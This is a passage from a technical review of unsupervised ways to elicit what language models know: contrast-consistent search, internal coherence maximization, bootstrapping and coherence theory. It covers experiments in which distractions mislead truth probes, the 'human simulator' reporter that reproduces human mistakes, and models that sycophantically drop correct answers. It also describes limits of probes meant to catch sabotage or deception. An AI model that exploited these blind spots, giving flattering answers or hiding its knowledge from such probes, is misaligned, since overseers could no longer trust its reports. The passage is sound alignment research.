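The mix of questions is a less obvious choice. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) points out that all the original experiments used training sets balanced between the two answers. Suppose that being true adds 1 to some activation and being false subtracts 1. If half the answers are "yes", the average over the "Yes" texts is 0, so normalisation leaves the signal intact. If 99% are "yes", the average is 0.98, and subtracting it leaves nearly all of these texts at 0.02. If every answer is "yes", normalisation removes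 the signal completely, along with the effect of the word "Yes".

Results from real models only partly match this. Canavan and colleagues found that CCS did significantly worse when every maths solution in the training set was correct, as expected, but did about as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. They also trained unsupervised methods on computer commands that were 99% or 100% safe and tested whether the methods could rank safe commands above malicious ones. None got more than 75% of these comparisons right, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer looking for rare sabotage would face this kind of imbalance, and could not correct it without some idea of which examples were malicious.

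Someone has to decide whether a high or low probe output means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the predictions both ways and kept the higher accuracy, as did Wen and colleagues, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would be scored as 70% accurate. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues, following Roger, compare CCS with untrained random probes instead of coin flips.

In principle, we can set the sign without labels. Take two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides. If the probe is tracking truth correctly, exactly one is true, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement, and the side it falls on is the false side. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang) used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. The missing information comes from the word "and". If we reversed every truth value, "and" would behave like "or", so the method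 works only if the model handles the two words correctly. That seems fairly safe to assume for simple statements, and it is a much weaker assumption than trusting a person to label them all.

A few labels would also be enough to set the probe's sign. If the probe is 71% accurate with the right sign, one randomly chosen question with a known answer sets the sign correctly 71% of the time, and a majority vote over eleven such questions does so about 93% of the time. This reduces the need for trust from a label for every question to about a dozen labels. But those labels have to be for questions that people can answer. On those questions, a probe that tracks the truth and a probe that tracks what well-informed people believe will give the same answers, so the labels can't be used to distinguish them. The two probes would disagree where well-informed people are wrong, and those are the cases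 for which Burns and colleagues wanted a method without human labels.

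## Salience: which feature an unlabelled search finds

A huge number of labellings satisfy the CCS loss, and which one a training run ends with depends largely on salience. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) define a salient feature as a direction along which the data vary a lot. Suppose the two texts in each contrast pair differ by +2 or −2 along one direction, depending on which text is true, and by +3 or −3 along another, depending on which text agrees with a character in the prompt. The variances are 4 and 9, so PCA finds the character's opinion. If a less emphatic prompt shrank the second difference to +1 or −1, PCA would find truth instead.

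Even without labels, a search therefore favours some features over others. We can call this ranking its salience prior. Using an unlabelled search means trusting that truth ranks above every other feature that passes the consistency test.

### Who sets the salience prior

Several people influence salience, though nobody sets it deliberately. The developer chooses the architecture and the training data, and whoever runs the search chooses the prompt, the layer and the starting weights. Recent work on probes trained with correct labels shows how much these choices matter. An unlabelled search has less information to guide it, so it should be at least as sensitive to these choices.

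Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified new statements of the same kind almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, they misclassified nearly all statements containing "not", such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." At layer 7, a direction that reverses when the sentence contains "not" explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for a direction that doesn't reverse. The two were about equal at layer 12, and the direction that doesn't reverse was stronger by the middle layers. Someone who chose an early layer and tested only affirmative sentences would wrongly conclude that they had found a general truth direction.

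Training after pretraining also changes which features align. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four kinds of true and false statements, then used them to detect sycophantic lies, where a model drops its original answer to agree with the user. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes ranked 74% of pairs correctly before this further training and 62% after it (guessing would give 50%), a drop the developers presumably did not intend.

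We can partly inspect the salience prior by ranking directions by variance. But, as with sentiment on COPA, a person still has to work out what each direction represents, either by reading examples or by testing it against labels for features they have thought of.

### The planted distractions

Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small change to the prompts can change which feature an unlabelled search finds. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and unsupervised methods classified the reviews well from its activations. They then added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. PCA and k-means, a standard method for sorting data into groups, now separated the prompts by their last word. CCS was less predictable, but in a substantial number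 of 50 runs that differed only in their starting weights, it matched the random words perfectly. A probe trained on correct labels still worked, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

It may seem strange that this could happen, since both texts in a contrast pair end with the same random word and CCS looks for something that differs between them. Laurito and colleagues explain it by supposing that models also represent combinations of features. Suppose the activations along one direction look like this:

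| Label in the text | Last word "Banana" | Last word "Shed" |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" | +1 | −1 |
| "negative" | −1 | +1 |

The average score is zero for the "positive" texts and for the "negative" texts, so normalisation changes nothing. The two scores in every pair are opposite, as the loss requires. But a probe that uses this direction will classify every Banana prompt as "positive" and every Shed prompt as "negative", regardless of the review's content.

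Real datasets rarely contain anything so arbitrary, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion. However, each text ends with "positive" or "negative", and Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only be detecting whether that word matches the one in Alice's sentence. The experiment therefore shows that the methods can miss the right feature, but not that they found the model's representation of what Alice believes.

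A third experiment avoided the matching words, because Alice never gave an opinion on the passage being classified. The task was to choose the passage's topic. The prompt included worked examples in which Alice, an anti-capitalist, gave the wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. On new passages about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while still doing well on other topics. PCA and k-means were usually right on both kinds of passage.

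Farquhar and colleagues' last two tests added no distraction. One used the questions about common misconceptions described earlier. Chinchilla's accuracy on these also improved when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, but differences between prompts were less systematic in the two other models. The other test compared CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods were each 80% accurate and their errors were independent, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). CCS and PCA agreed more often than such a calculation predicts, which suggests that they tend to find the same prominent feature. They could also agree because some questions are harder for any method.

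These effects vary between models. When Laurito and colleagues repeated the tests on Mistral-7B, random words again reduced CCS's accuracy to about chance, but only a few probes matched Alice's opinion. Probes on other models matched it more often, though less than the original results suggested, and a topic-classification result did not replicate on any of three models. The problem is therefore less universal than it first appeared, but a developer can't assume that a search that worked on one model will work on the next.

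### More realistic distractions

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on data closer to what a developer might face. They used Llama 3.1 models, which are now old, that had not been trained on human preferences. Besides CCS and PCA, they tried asking the model directly and bootstrapping, in which the model labels some examples, then relabels them over several rounds with its previous labels in the prompt. They also tested easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains on easy examples with reliable labels, hoping the result also works on harder ones. The easy examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger.

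In the first test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. Adding a sentence in which a professor endorsed the answer of a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense usually by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that this is because the professor's opinion is the most salient of the three. That seems likely, although they inferred salience from the loss of accuracy and did not measure it separately.

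The next test used statements from LIAR, a dataset of fact-checked political claims. Each statement had uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better, as they should. When it was about accuracy, all the methods except ensembles of PCA probes still matched the political labels better. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these claims are true, but that alone would make the answers random rather than correlated with political leaning. Similarly, when the prompt was about whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

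Easy-to-hard generalisation had the same problems, but it had an advantage when the unlabelled data were unbalanced, because it never used them. In the earlier test, where almost all the computer commands were safe, it ranked 87% of pairs correctly with the larger Llama model, well above the unsupervised methods, but only 67% with the smaller one. Even the 87% may partly reflect differences in authorship rather than recognition of malice, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones.

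A third set of tests asked whether methods know when a question has no objective answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and the value judgements scores in between. To measure this, they calculated how much of the total variation comes from the maths:

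relative confidence = ½V(maths) / (½V(maths) + ½V(politics) + ¼(difference in average score)²)

Here V is the variance of the scores. If the maths and political scores are all +2 or −2, and both sets have the same average, relative confidence is 50%. If the political scores shrink to +0.5 or −0.5, it rises to 94%. Some methods ranked more than 80% of the maths solutions correctly, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% relative confidence. CCS partly separated the examples by dataset. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that people are unlikely to mix these two kinds of question in practice, so this is weaker evidence than the LIAR result. But it does show that a score near zero or one doesn't guarantee that the question has a correct answer.

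Without the right answers to check against, a developer would not see any of these failures. A method for catching AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss might do well on ordinary maths problems but track the wrong feature when used to detect lawbreaking. Canavan and colleagues warn that the problem could go unnoticed until the method fails catastrophically.

### The human simulator

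Researchers worry most that the search will be distracted by a model's representation of what people believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with a story about an AI system guarding a diamond. Part of the system predicts what a security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they can tell what happened from the video.

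The reporter can get all the training questions right in two ways. A direct translator puts what the system has inferred about the room into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. Both report an obvious theft. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a fake that nobody could detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. The training labels don't distinguish between them, and if the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces those mistakes.

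Training will still favour either the translator or the simulator for some other reason, such as simplicity or speed. Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to ensure that it favours the translator, and kept finding counterexamples. One proposal was to reward reporters for using only the early stages of the system's predictions. The translator can answer once the system has predicted that the thief takes the diamond, whereas the simulator seems to need the whole video. But if the thief rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal anything, what people will believe is settled before what actually happens, and a simulator could answer before the translator.

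*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), turns this argument into theorems. A model might learn to say whether code is correct from an engineer whose training verdicts are all right, but who would miss some flaws in trickier code. If the training method does not favour any one of the systems that do equally well in training, it may produce one that predicts the engineer's verdict instead of one that reports its own belief. If the training verdicts instead contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, a sufficiently capable system is certain to learn the verdicts, including the mistakes.

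The first result shows only that this may happen, not how likely it is. It also covers only training methods that depend on behaviour alone and don't favour one equally capable system over another. Real training always favours some systems at least slightly, and it might favour honest ones. A method that examines activations could also tell apart two systems that behave identically. But anyone relying on either possibility is trusting something like a salience prior, because the feedback doesn't settle the matter. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI system and the people divide the world into the same variables, which might make the problem easier than it really is.

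CCS isn't trained on human labels, so it doesn't learn human errors directly from them. But models may still represent what people believe, because this helps them predict text. We don't know how often those beliefs would be more salient than the truth on questions beyond human ability, since we would need to know the answers to check.

### Ways to find the right feature

Burns suggested listing the few features that behave like truth and picking the right one. Newer evidence suggests the list would be long even before we add the beliefs of different groups of people. Ying and colleagues used labels to extract five directions that work across all the kinds of truth they studied, three shared by four kinds, six shared by three, and another four for each kind separately. Probes trained on one kind, such as facts about the world or events in fiction, usually worked on the others but did little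 better than chance on sycophantic lies.

They also did little better than chance when the model had been told to play a dishonest person. The researchers counted true statements as the lies in that test, because they went against the instruction. A perfect detector of literal truth would have got every comparison wrong, so somebody had to decide which kind of honesty to look for. However, a probe trained on labelled examples of every kind of deception tested did well on all of them. This supports Burns in that a general direction exists, but finding it took labels from every kind of case. Ying and colleagues warn that a new kind of deception could still get past the probe.

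Another approach is to remove distractions before the search begins. Cluster normalisation, from Laurito and colleagues, averages the two activations in each contrast pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and then normalises each group separately. Truth should mostly cancel out of the average, because one text is true and the other false, so the groups should reflect other features. In the Banana and Shed example, the "positive" texts in the Banana group all have +1, and subtracting the group's average leaves zero. These were the results on Mistral-7B:

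| Test | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Common misconceptions | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |

The method works well on distractions that sort the data into clear groups. It didn't help with misconceptions, where there was no planted feature to remove, and Laurito and colleagues say it can't distinguish a model's knowledge from its simulation of someone else's. Canavan and colleagues found that it made no appreciable difference against the professor's opinion in maths problems, possibly because the professor gives a different number each time, so the prompts don't fall into neat groups. Normalising a group could also erase the truth signal if every review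 in it were positive, just as it does for a whole dataset with only one answer.

A search could also keep many features and combine them. Canavan and colleagues built ensembles of 128 or 256 probes, some with random weights and some from PCA. One version added probes one at a time, reversing any that disagreed with the group on more than half of the examples. This needs no labels, but it favours whatever most probes agree on, even if that is a shared distraction. Another version weighted each probe by how well it did on the easy labelled examples. A probe that ranked 90% of the easy pairs correctly received about 55 times the weight of one that ranked 50% correctly. Ensembles of PCA probes were the exception on LIAR, so combining features can help, but no version was reliable across all the tests.

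Easy labels are attractive because they require little trust in the labeller. Almost anyone can check which of two numbers is larger. But we have to trust instead that the feature separating the easy examples also separates the hard ones. Poulis and colleagues found that it often doesn't. Probes trained on simple facts got much worse when judging a statement required a few steps of counting or arithmetic. A developer can measure this decline on moderately hard questions, but has to guess how it continues on questions people can't answer.

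The remaining option is stricter consistency rules, which Farquhar and colleagues expect could rule out features like whether a prompt ends in "Banana" or "Shed". If that last word is random, a probe that follows it will often accept "A and B" while rejecting A. But a model's representation of a person's false beliefs would pass the same tests as the truth, because false beliefs can also be consistent. Someone who believes the myth that bats are blind, for example, also accepts "bats are blind and Paris is in France" and rejects "bats can see".

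Christiano and colleagues considered comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. If two break-ins are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a human simulator will report tampering only in that one, and a person might notice the inconsistency. But the reporter could learn to look consistent on whatever people can check. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth, but they consider their argument far from conclusive. Real people also contradict themselves, so enough tests might expose a faithful copy of one person's beliefs. A version of common opinion with the contradictions removed would be much harder to catch, especially if the people writing the tests share that opinion.

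## Internal coherence maximization: labels a model finds mutually predictable

Contrast-consistent search scores each question separately, whereas internal coherence maximization (ICM) looks for labels that predict one another across questions. Wen and colleagues introduced ICM in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, partly in response to the objection that many features besides truth can pass a simple consistency test. They reasoned that a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others only if they all follow a single concept. The hope is that, with the right task description, this will be the concept people want.

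### The score

Each example is a claim followed by "I think this Claim is", and its label is "True" or "False". To score a set of labelled examples D, ICM hides one label, shows the model every other example with its label, and records the log probability that the model gives to the hidden one. It does this for each example in turn and adds up the results to get P(D), the mutual predictability. It then subtracts I(D), a count of contradictions:

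U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

People write the rule that defines a contradiction. For questions with right answers, the rule is that two different answers to the same question can't both be true. For comparisons, it is that A can't beat B while B beats A. Without such a rule, a set with the same label everywhere could score very well, because each label would be easy to predict from the others. The weight α, which starts at 50, sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions.

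Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the small programs that check code) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4, which leaves four of the 16 possible labellings. The original example has no numbers, so this table uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic:

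| Claims labelled true | Probability of each label, given the other three | α × P(D) | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.60 | −102 | 0 | −102 |
| 2 and 3, or 1 and 4 | 0.50 | −139 | 0 | −139 |
| All four | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

(The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.)

The best consistent labelling favours honesty and correct code. Mixed labellings score poorly because a preference for honesty over lying makes a preference for hacking tests unlikely. Labelling claims 1 and 3 true is just as consistent as labelling 2 and 4 true, and the CCS loss would not distinguish between them. ICM solves this problem of reversed labels because the model learned in pretraining to associate the word "harmless" with honesty.

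In the last row, labelling everything true scores higher than the correct labels, even after the penalty. The penalty is light when α is 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone still left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

### The search

Nobody can try every labelling of 2,000 examples, so ICM looks for a good one step by step:

1. Pick eight examples at random and give them random labels. With no labelled examples the model has little idea of the task, but labelling everything at random tends to trap the search in a bad solution.
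2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds more likely given the current ones.
3. If two labels now contradict each other, try every consistent combination for that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).
5. Lower T, called the temperature, and go back to step 2.

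This is a form of simulated annealing, which accepts some bad changes early so that the search doesn't get stuck. T starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 after 1,000 steps, so the chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 points falls from 61% to 2%.

The repair step lets a new label overturn an old one. In an example from the first version of the paper by Wen and colleagues, the search has already labelled "5 + 5 = 8" true when it reaches "5 + 5 = 10". It compares the two consistent options, each with one claim true and the other false, and can correct the earlier mistake instead of rejecting the new claim. This may be why the starting labels matter so little. When all of them were wrong, accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately.

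The finished labels then serve as examples in a prompt or as data for further training.

### How well the labels work

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 models, which are now old. This is how accurate the models were with each kind of label, next to the best result from CCS:

| Task | ICM | Correct labels | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking school maths (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.0% |
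| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% | not tested |

The gender task comes closest to the case that matters most for oversight, where people can't judge the answers. Five annotators were right only about 60% of the time, but the bloggers had stated their gender, so the researchers could still check the model. On Alpaca, "accuracy" means agreement with the majority of four human raters. ICM matched the majority better than training on single raters' labels did. That result is useful, but it doesn't show that the model is better than people at identifying helpful answers.

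The TruthfulQA figure is probably too high. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues point out in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) that the consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels. It required all the right answers to a question to share one label and all the wrong answers to share the other. For a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, four wrong answers name London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule forces all four to have the same label. They can't all be true, so a model could label them correctly without knowing anything about Saint Petersburg.

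Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original prompts ended with a stray space, which makes a Llama model predict a number next. This may partly explain why asking the model directly got about 75% on the gender task in their experiments, compared with about 65% in the original ones. ICM still helped, but it had less room to improve on direct prompting.

A different result has held up better. Wen and colleagues found that models did substantially worse with labels that were exactly as accurate as ICM's but had randomly scattered errors. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same when they used ICM to infer the opinions of different groups, with a gap of roughly eight points on two sets of survey questions. Feng also co-authored the original paper. ICM's errors therefore seem to follow the model's own understanding of the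 task. That makes the labels better for training, but it could also make the errors harder to notice, because a consistent mistake looks like a rule.

### An assistant trained without human labels

Wen and colleagues based their chat assistant on a commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet, and trained its reward model on 5,000 comparisons labelled with ICM. They trained a second assistant the same way, but with high-quality human labels. The two did about equally well on average, though the ICM assistant was better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding.

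However, the two assistants' similar scores in this comparison came from another reward model, a production-grade one built on Claude 4 Opus. If that model and the ICM reward model miss the same flaws, the scores would not reveal them.

ICM did less well when the reward models were tested directly. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, ICM labels did slightly better than the same number of human labels. With Claude 4 Sonnet, human labels did better on average, and on two difficult test sets the reward model trained on them reached 66% accuracy while most of the others were close to guessing. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the tasks. They may be right, but in this comparison ICM did worse relative to human labels with the stronger model.

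### Where it fails

ICM can't find a concept that the model doesn't connect with the task description, which is why it did no better than chance on the poems about the sun. A human rater with the same instructions would have failed too, so the failure alone is a weak criticism of ICM. But a rater might have asked what "better" meant, whereas ICM returns a full set of labels even when the description leaves that unclear. Adding "we like poems about the sun" to the description would probably have fixed the problem, so whoever writes the description can supply most of the standard for judging the poems in one sentence.

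The consistency rule matters much more on some tasks than others. When the researchers removed it, the search on Alpaca almost always ended with the same label on every example. On TruthfulQA this rarely happened, and results were only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues concluded that the rule mainly prevents this collapse and that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance.

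### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

Shrivastava and colleagues doubted that conclusion after testing the parts of ICM separately. Prompts containing a few randomly labelled examples closed 53–93% of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. On Alpaca, one randomly labelled example did almost as well as correct labels. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model what the task looks like.

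Their main alternative was bootstrapped few-shot labelling ("few-shot" means that the prompt includes some examples):

1. Ask the model directly to label a random batch of examples.
2. Put eight of these examples in a prompt, four labelled true and four labelled false, and have the model label a new batch.
3. Put a larger number of the new labels in a longer prompt, and use it for the final answers.

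Bootstrapping closed 83–100% of the gap when combined with removing contradictions after each round. This shows that a simple procedure can get most of the benefit without the search, but it doesn't show that mutual predictability is irrelevant. Bootstrapping never calculates mutual predictability, but may increase it indirectly because each round's labels depend on the previous round's.

Bootstrapping also needs much less compute than ICM. Each time ICM evaluates a label, it recalculates the probability of every other label, so the compute it needs grows with the square of the number of examples. ICM took hours to label 256 examples on four high-end chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

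Neither method clearly replaces correct labels when there is more training data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by around 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods improved less or not at all, and some collapsed to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size. They suggest that larger training runs teach a model new things, and that labels from the same model can't do this.

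They also had trouble reproducing ICM itself. Using the published code and settings that the original researchers confirmed, they saw label accuracy on Alpaca rise to about 75% and then fall to about 46% before the search had finished. Other researchers told them of similar problems. A developer without the correct labels would not know when accuracy had peaked, and so would not know when to stop the search.

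On the other hand, one of the original researchers replicated the findings on a different model with separate code, and an outside group has also had good results. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgements with four open models. On 2,024 judgements sampled from Norm Bank, ICM was at least 81% accurate with every model and beat the chat versions of the same models. On a second dataset, ETHICS, Mistral 7B's accuracy on common-sense morality rose from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask the model to pick the more pleasant of two experiences, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

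But accuracy here means agreement with crowd workers. For ETHICS, they were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset left out cases on which they disagreed. A model that had learned common opinion in those countries would do very well. We can't tell from the experiment whether ICM would find the right answer if common opinion were wrong. Canavan and colleagues' tests with political claims are not encouraging, because bootstrapping tracked political leaning better than accuracy.

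### What people still supply

ICM removes people from labelling, but they still have to write the task description and the consistency rule. The task description may account for much of ICM's success. In an online discussion of the paper by Wen and colleagues, one person who was replicating it attributed much of the success to the consistency rule and to words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts. TruthfulQA shows how easily the consistency rule can inadvertently encode the right answers.

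People also choose the dataset. The standard datasets make the task easier because they lack the difficulties that Canavan and colleagues built into their tests. Since ICM predicts each label from the other labels, adding or removing examples could change which concept fits the set best.

Finally, someone has to check that the model interprets the concept as intended. Wen and colleagues write that "we would still need humans in the loop" for several parts of training. They suggest that people write a set of principles, use ICM to label which answers follow them, and then check the model's interpretation, perhaps with scalable oversight methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, says human input is still necessary because ICM gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

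This human input could be small. When Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to infer how people in 13 countries would answer survey questions, its labels worked about as well as the real answers on average (71.7% accuracy compared with 71.2%). But they gave no significant improvement for Nigeria or Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse. The researchers then picked three countries with poor results and looked for questions where the other labels did little to help the model predict the answer. After they added human answers to four such questions, accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random.

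This is good evidence that a few well-chosen labels can replace many, and that ICM can help people choose them. But the researchers knew which countries needed help because they had the real survey results. The coherence score would have misled them, since it fell in all three countries as accuracy rose. A high score means only that the labels fit what the model learned in pretraining, which *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* treats formally as a prior.

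## Why coherence is measured against a prior

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) rewards labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, so what counts as coherent depends on the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), builds a theory on this dependence. The theory is meant to explain how ICM, bootstrapping and debate without a judge can improve accuracy when nobody supplies labels for the task.

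### Coherence as a joint probability

Take a list of questions with one answer to each. We can ask a model how probable it finds the first answer, then the second given the first, then the third given the first two, and so on. The coherence of the whole set is the sum of the logarithms:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ given a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

This equals the logarithm of the joint probability, so the order of the questions makes no difference. Language models only approximate this, because reordering the examples in a prompt can change their answers. The logarithms are in base 2, so a probability of 0.5 gives −1.

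Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with someone's choice of sauces. Suppose a model has this prior, ignoring some tiny probabilities:

| | Burger: mayo | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayo | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Fries: other | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

If we ask only about the burger, mayo is the least likely answer, at 0.3 against 0.35 for each of the others. But mayo on both is the most likely pair. Its coherence is log₂ 0.3 = −1.74, compared with log₂ 0.175 = −2.51 for mustard and ketchup. Choosing the answers together can therefore give different results from choosing the model's most likely answer to each question separately.

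This calculation doesn't depend on what the person really eats. If the prior gave the mayo pair 0.1 and the four other pairs 0.225 each, mustard and ketchup would beat it, scoring −2.15 against −3.32. A language model's prior is a table like this, but with an entry for every possible combination of answers, which makes it far too large for anyone to read.

Coherence also measures how briefly we can describe a set of answers. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable things, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. Something with probability p needs about −log₂ p bits, so the mayo pair takes 1.74 bits and mustard with ketchup takes 2.51. A hundred true-or-false labels with no pattern take 100 bits. If the prior allows only one labelling and its exact reverse, with equal probability, one bit is enough. Maximising coherence means choosing the answers with the shortest description,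 which discourages unrelated answers. But the code depends on the prior, so a different prior would give short descriptions to different answers.

### How debate, bootstrapping and ICM fit in

Qiu and colleagues search for coherent answers with a standard method called Gibbs sampling. It picks a question, draws a new answer based on the current answers to all the others, and repeats. A setting called β controls how strongly the process favours probable answers. It would settle on the mayo pair 30% of the time with β at 1, and about 98% of the time with β at 10.

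Debate without a judge is exactly this process with two questions, why a claim is correct and why it is incorrect, as long as the debaters take turns. The published pseudocode has them revise simultaneously, which can break the equivalence. If the burger starts with mayo and the fries start with ketchup, simultaneous revision would change the burger to suit the ketchup and the fries to suit the mayo, and the two would never match. The result also doesn't apply to the original debate game, where a judge picks the winner.

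Bootstrapping is an approximation. In the simple version that Qiu and colleagues analyse, the model answers questions in sequence, with its earlier answers in the prompt, and never revises them. This gives the same probabilities as Gibbs sampling when β is 1, and the error grows as β moves away from 1. The approximation is therefore least reliable when a developer sets β high to get the most coherent answers.

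ICM optimises a variant of coherence called mutual predictability, which measures how well each answer can be predicted from all the others instead of only the earlier ones. In the sauce table, the mayo pair scores 0 because each answer makes the other certain. Mustard and ketchup score −2 because each gives the other a probability of 50%. These scores stay the same in the altered prior, where the mayo pair has a probability of only 0.1, so mutual predictability still favours mayo while coherence favours mustard and ketchup. A set of answers can therefore score highest on mutual predictability because the answers strongly imply one another, even if the model assigns the whole set a low probability. Many conspiracy theories have this structure. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree more closely when there are many loosely related questions, since a few extra answers then change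 each prediction very little.

### What the theorem establishes

The main theorem concerns a developer who has N labelled questions and wants to answer many more. The developer picks the set of answers with the best accuracy on the labelled questions after subtracting a penalty for long descriptions. Let D be the distribution that generated the correct answers, and P the prior. In simplified form, the theorem guarantees with high probability that

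accuracy ≥ a − c × KL(D‖P)

where a and c don't depend on the prior, and c is positive. KL(D‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits needed to describe answers from D with a code designed for P. It is zero when the two distributions match. If the sauce table is the prior and the altered version describes what people really eat, it is about 0.17 bits. The guarantee is strongest when the prior is as close as possible to the source of the correct answers.

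Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the best prior available, but that conclusion requires a further assumption. Pretraining brings a model close to the distribution that generated its training text, and that text includes myths, fiction and advertising as well as correct answers. On a question that most writers get wrong, another prior could be closer to the truth.

They acknowledge that the theorem has other limits. It concerns a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, and a method with the best lower bound can still do worse than others on ordinary problems. They haven't compared coherence with other regularizers, which are penalties that stop a system from fitting its training examples too closely. The theorem also requires the allowed chance of failure, δ, to be so small that log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length. If the answers take 100 bits to describe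 and "much larger" means ten times larger, one term in the bound subtracts √(2000/N) from the guaranteed accuracy, where N is the number of labelled questions. That is 10 percentage points with 200,000 questions, and with fewer than 2,000 the theorem guarantees nothing.

Referee-free schemes usually have no labelled questions for the task. To cover this case, Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone can be equivalent to balancing accuracy against description length, because the prior already reflects the examples that trained it. This is the part of the theory that applies most directly to unsupervised elicitation, but they give only a heuristic argument for it, not a proof.

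A rival theory, *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025), defines a set of coherent models and chooses the one closest to the starting model. The mathematics is different, but the starting model again determines the choice.

### Whose judgement is in the prior

Qiu and colleagues ask where the supervision comes from and answer that "the supervised signal is already embedded in the pretrained prior". In other words, people supplied the judgement earlier, by writing and selecting the training text and by training the model further.

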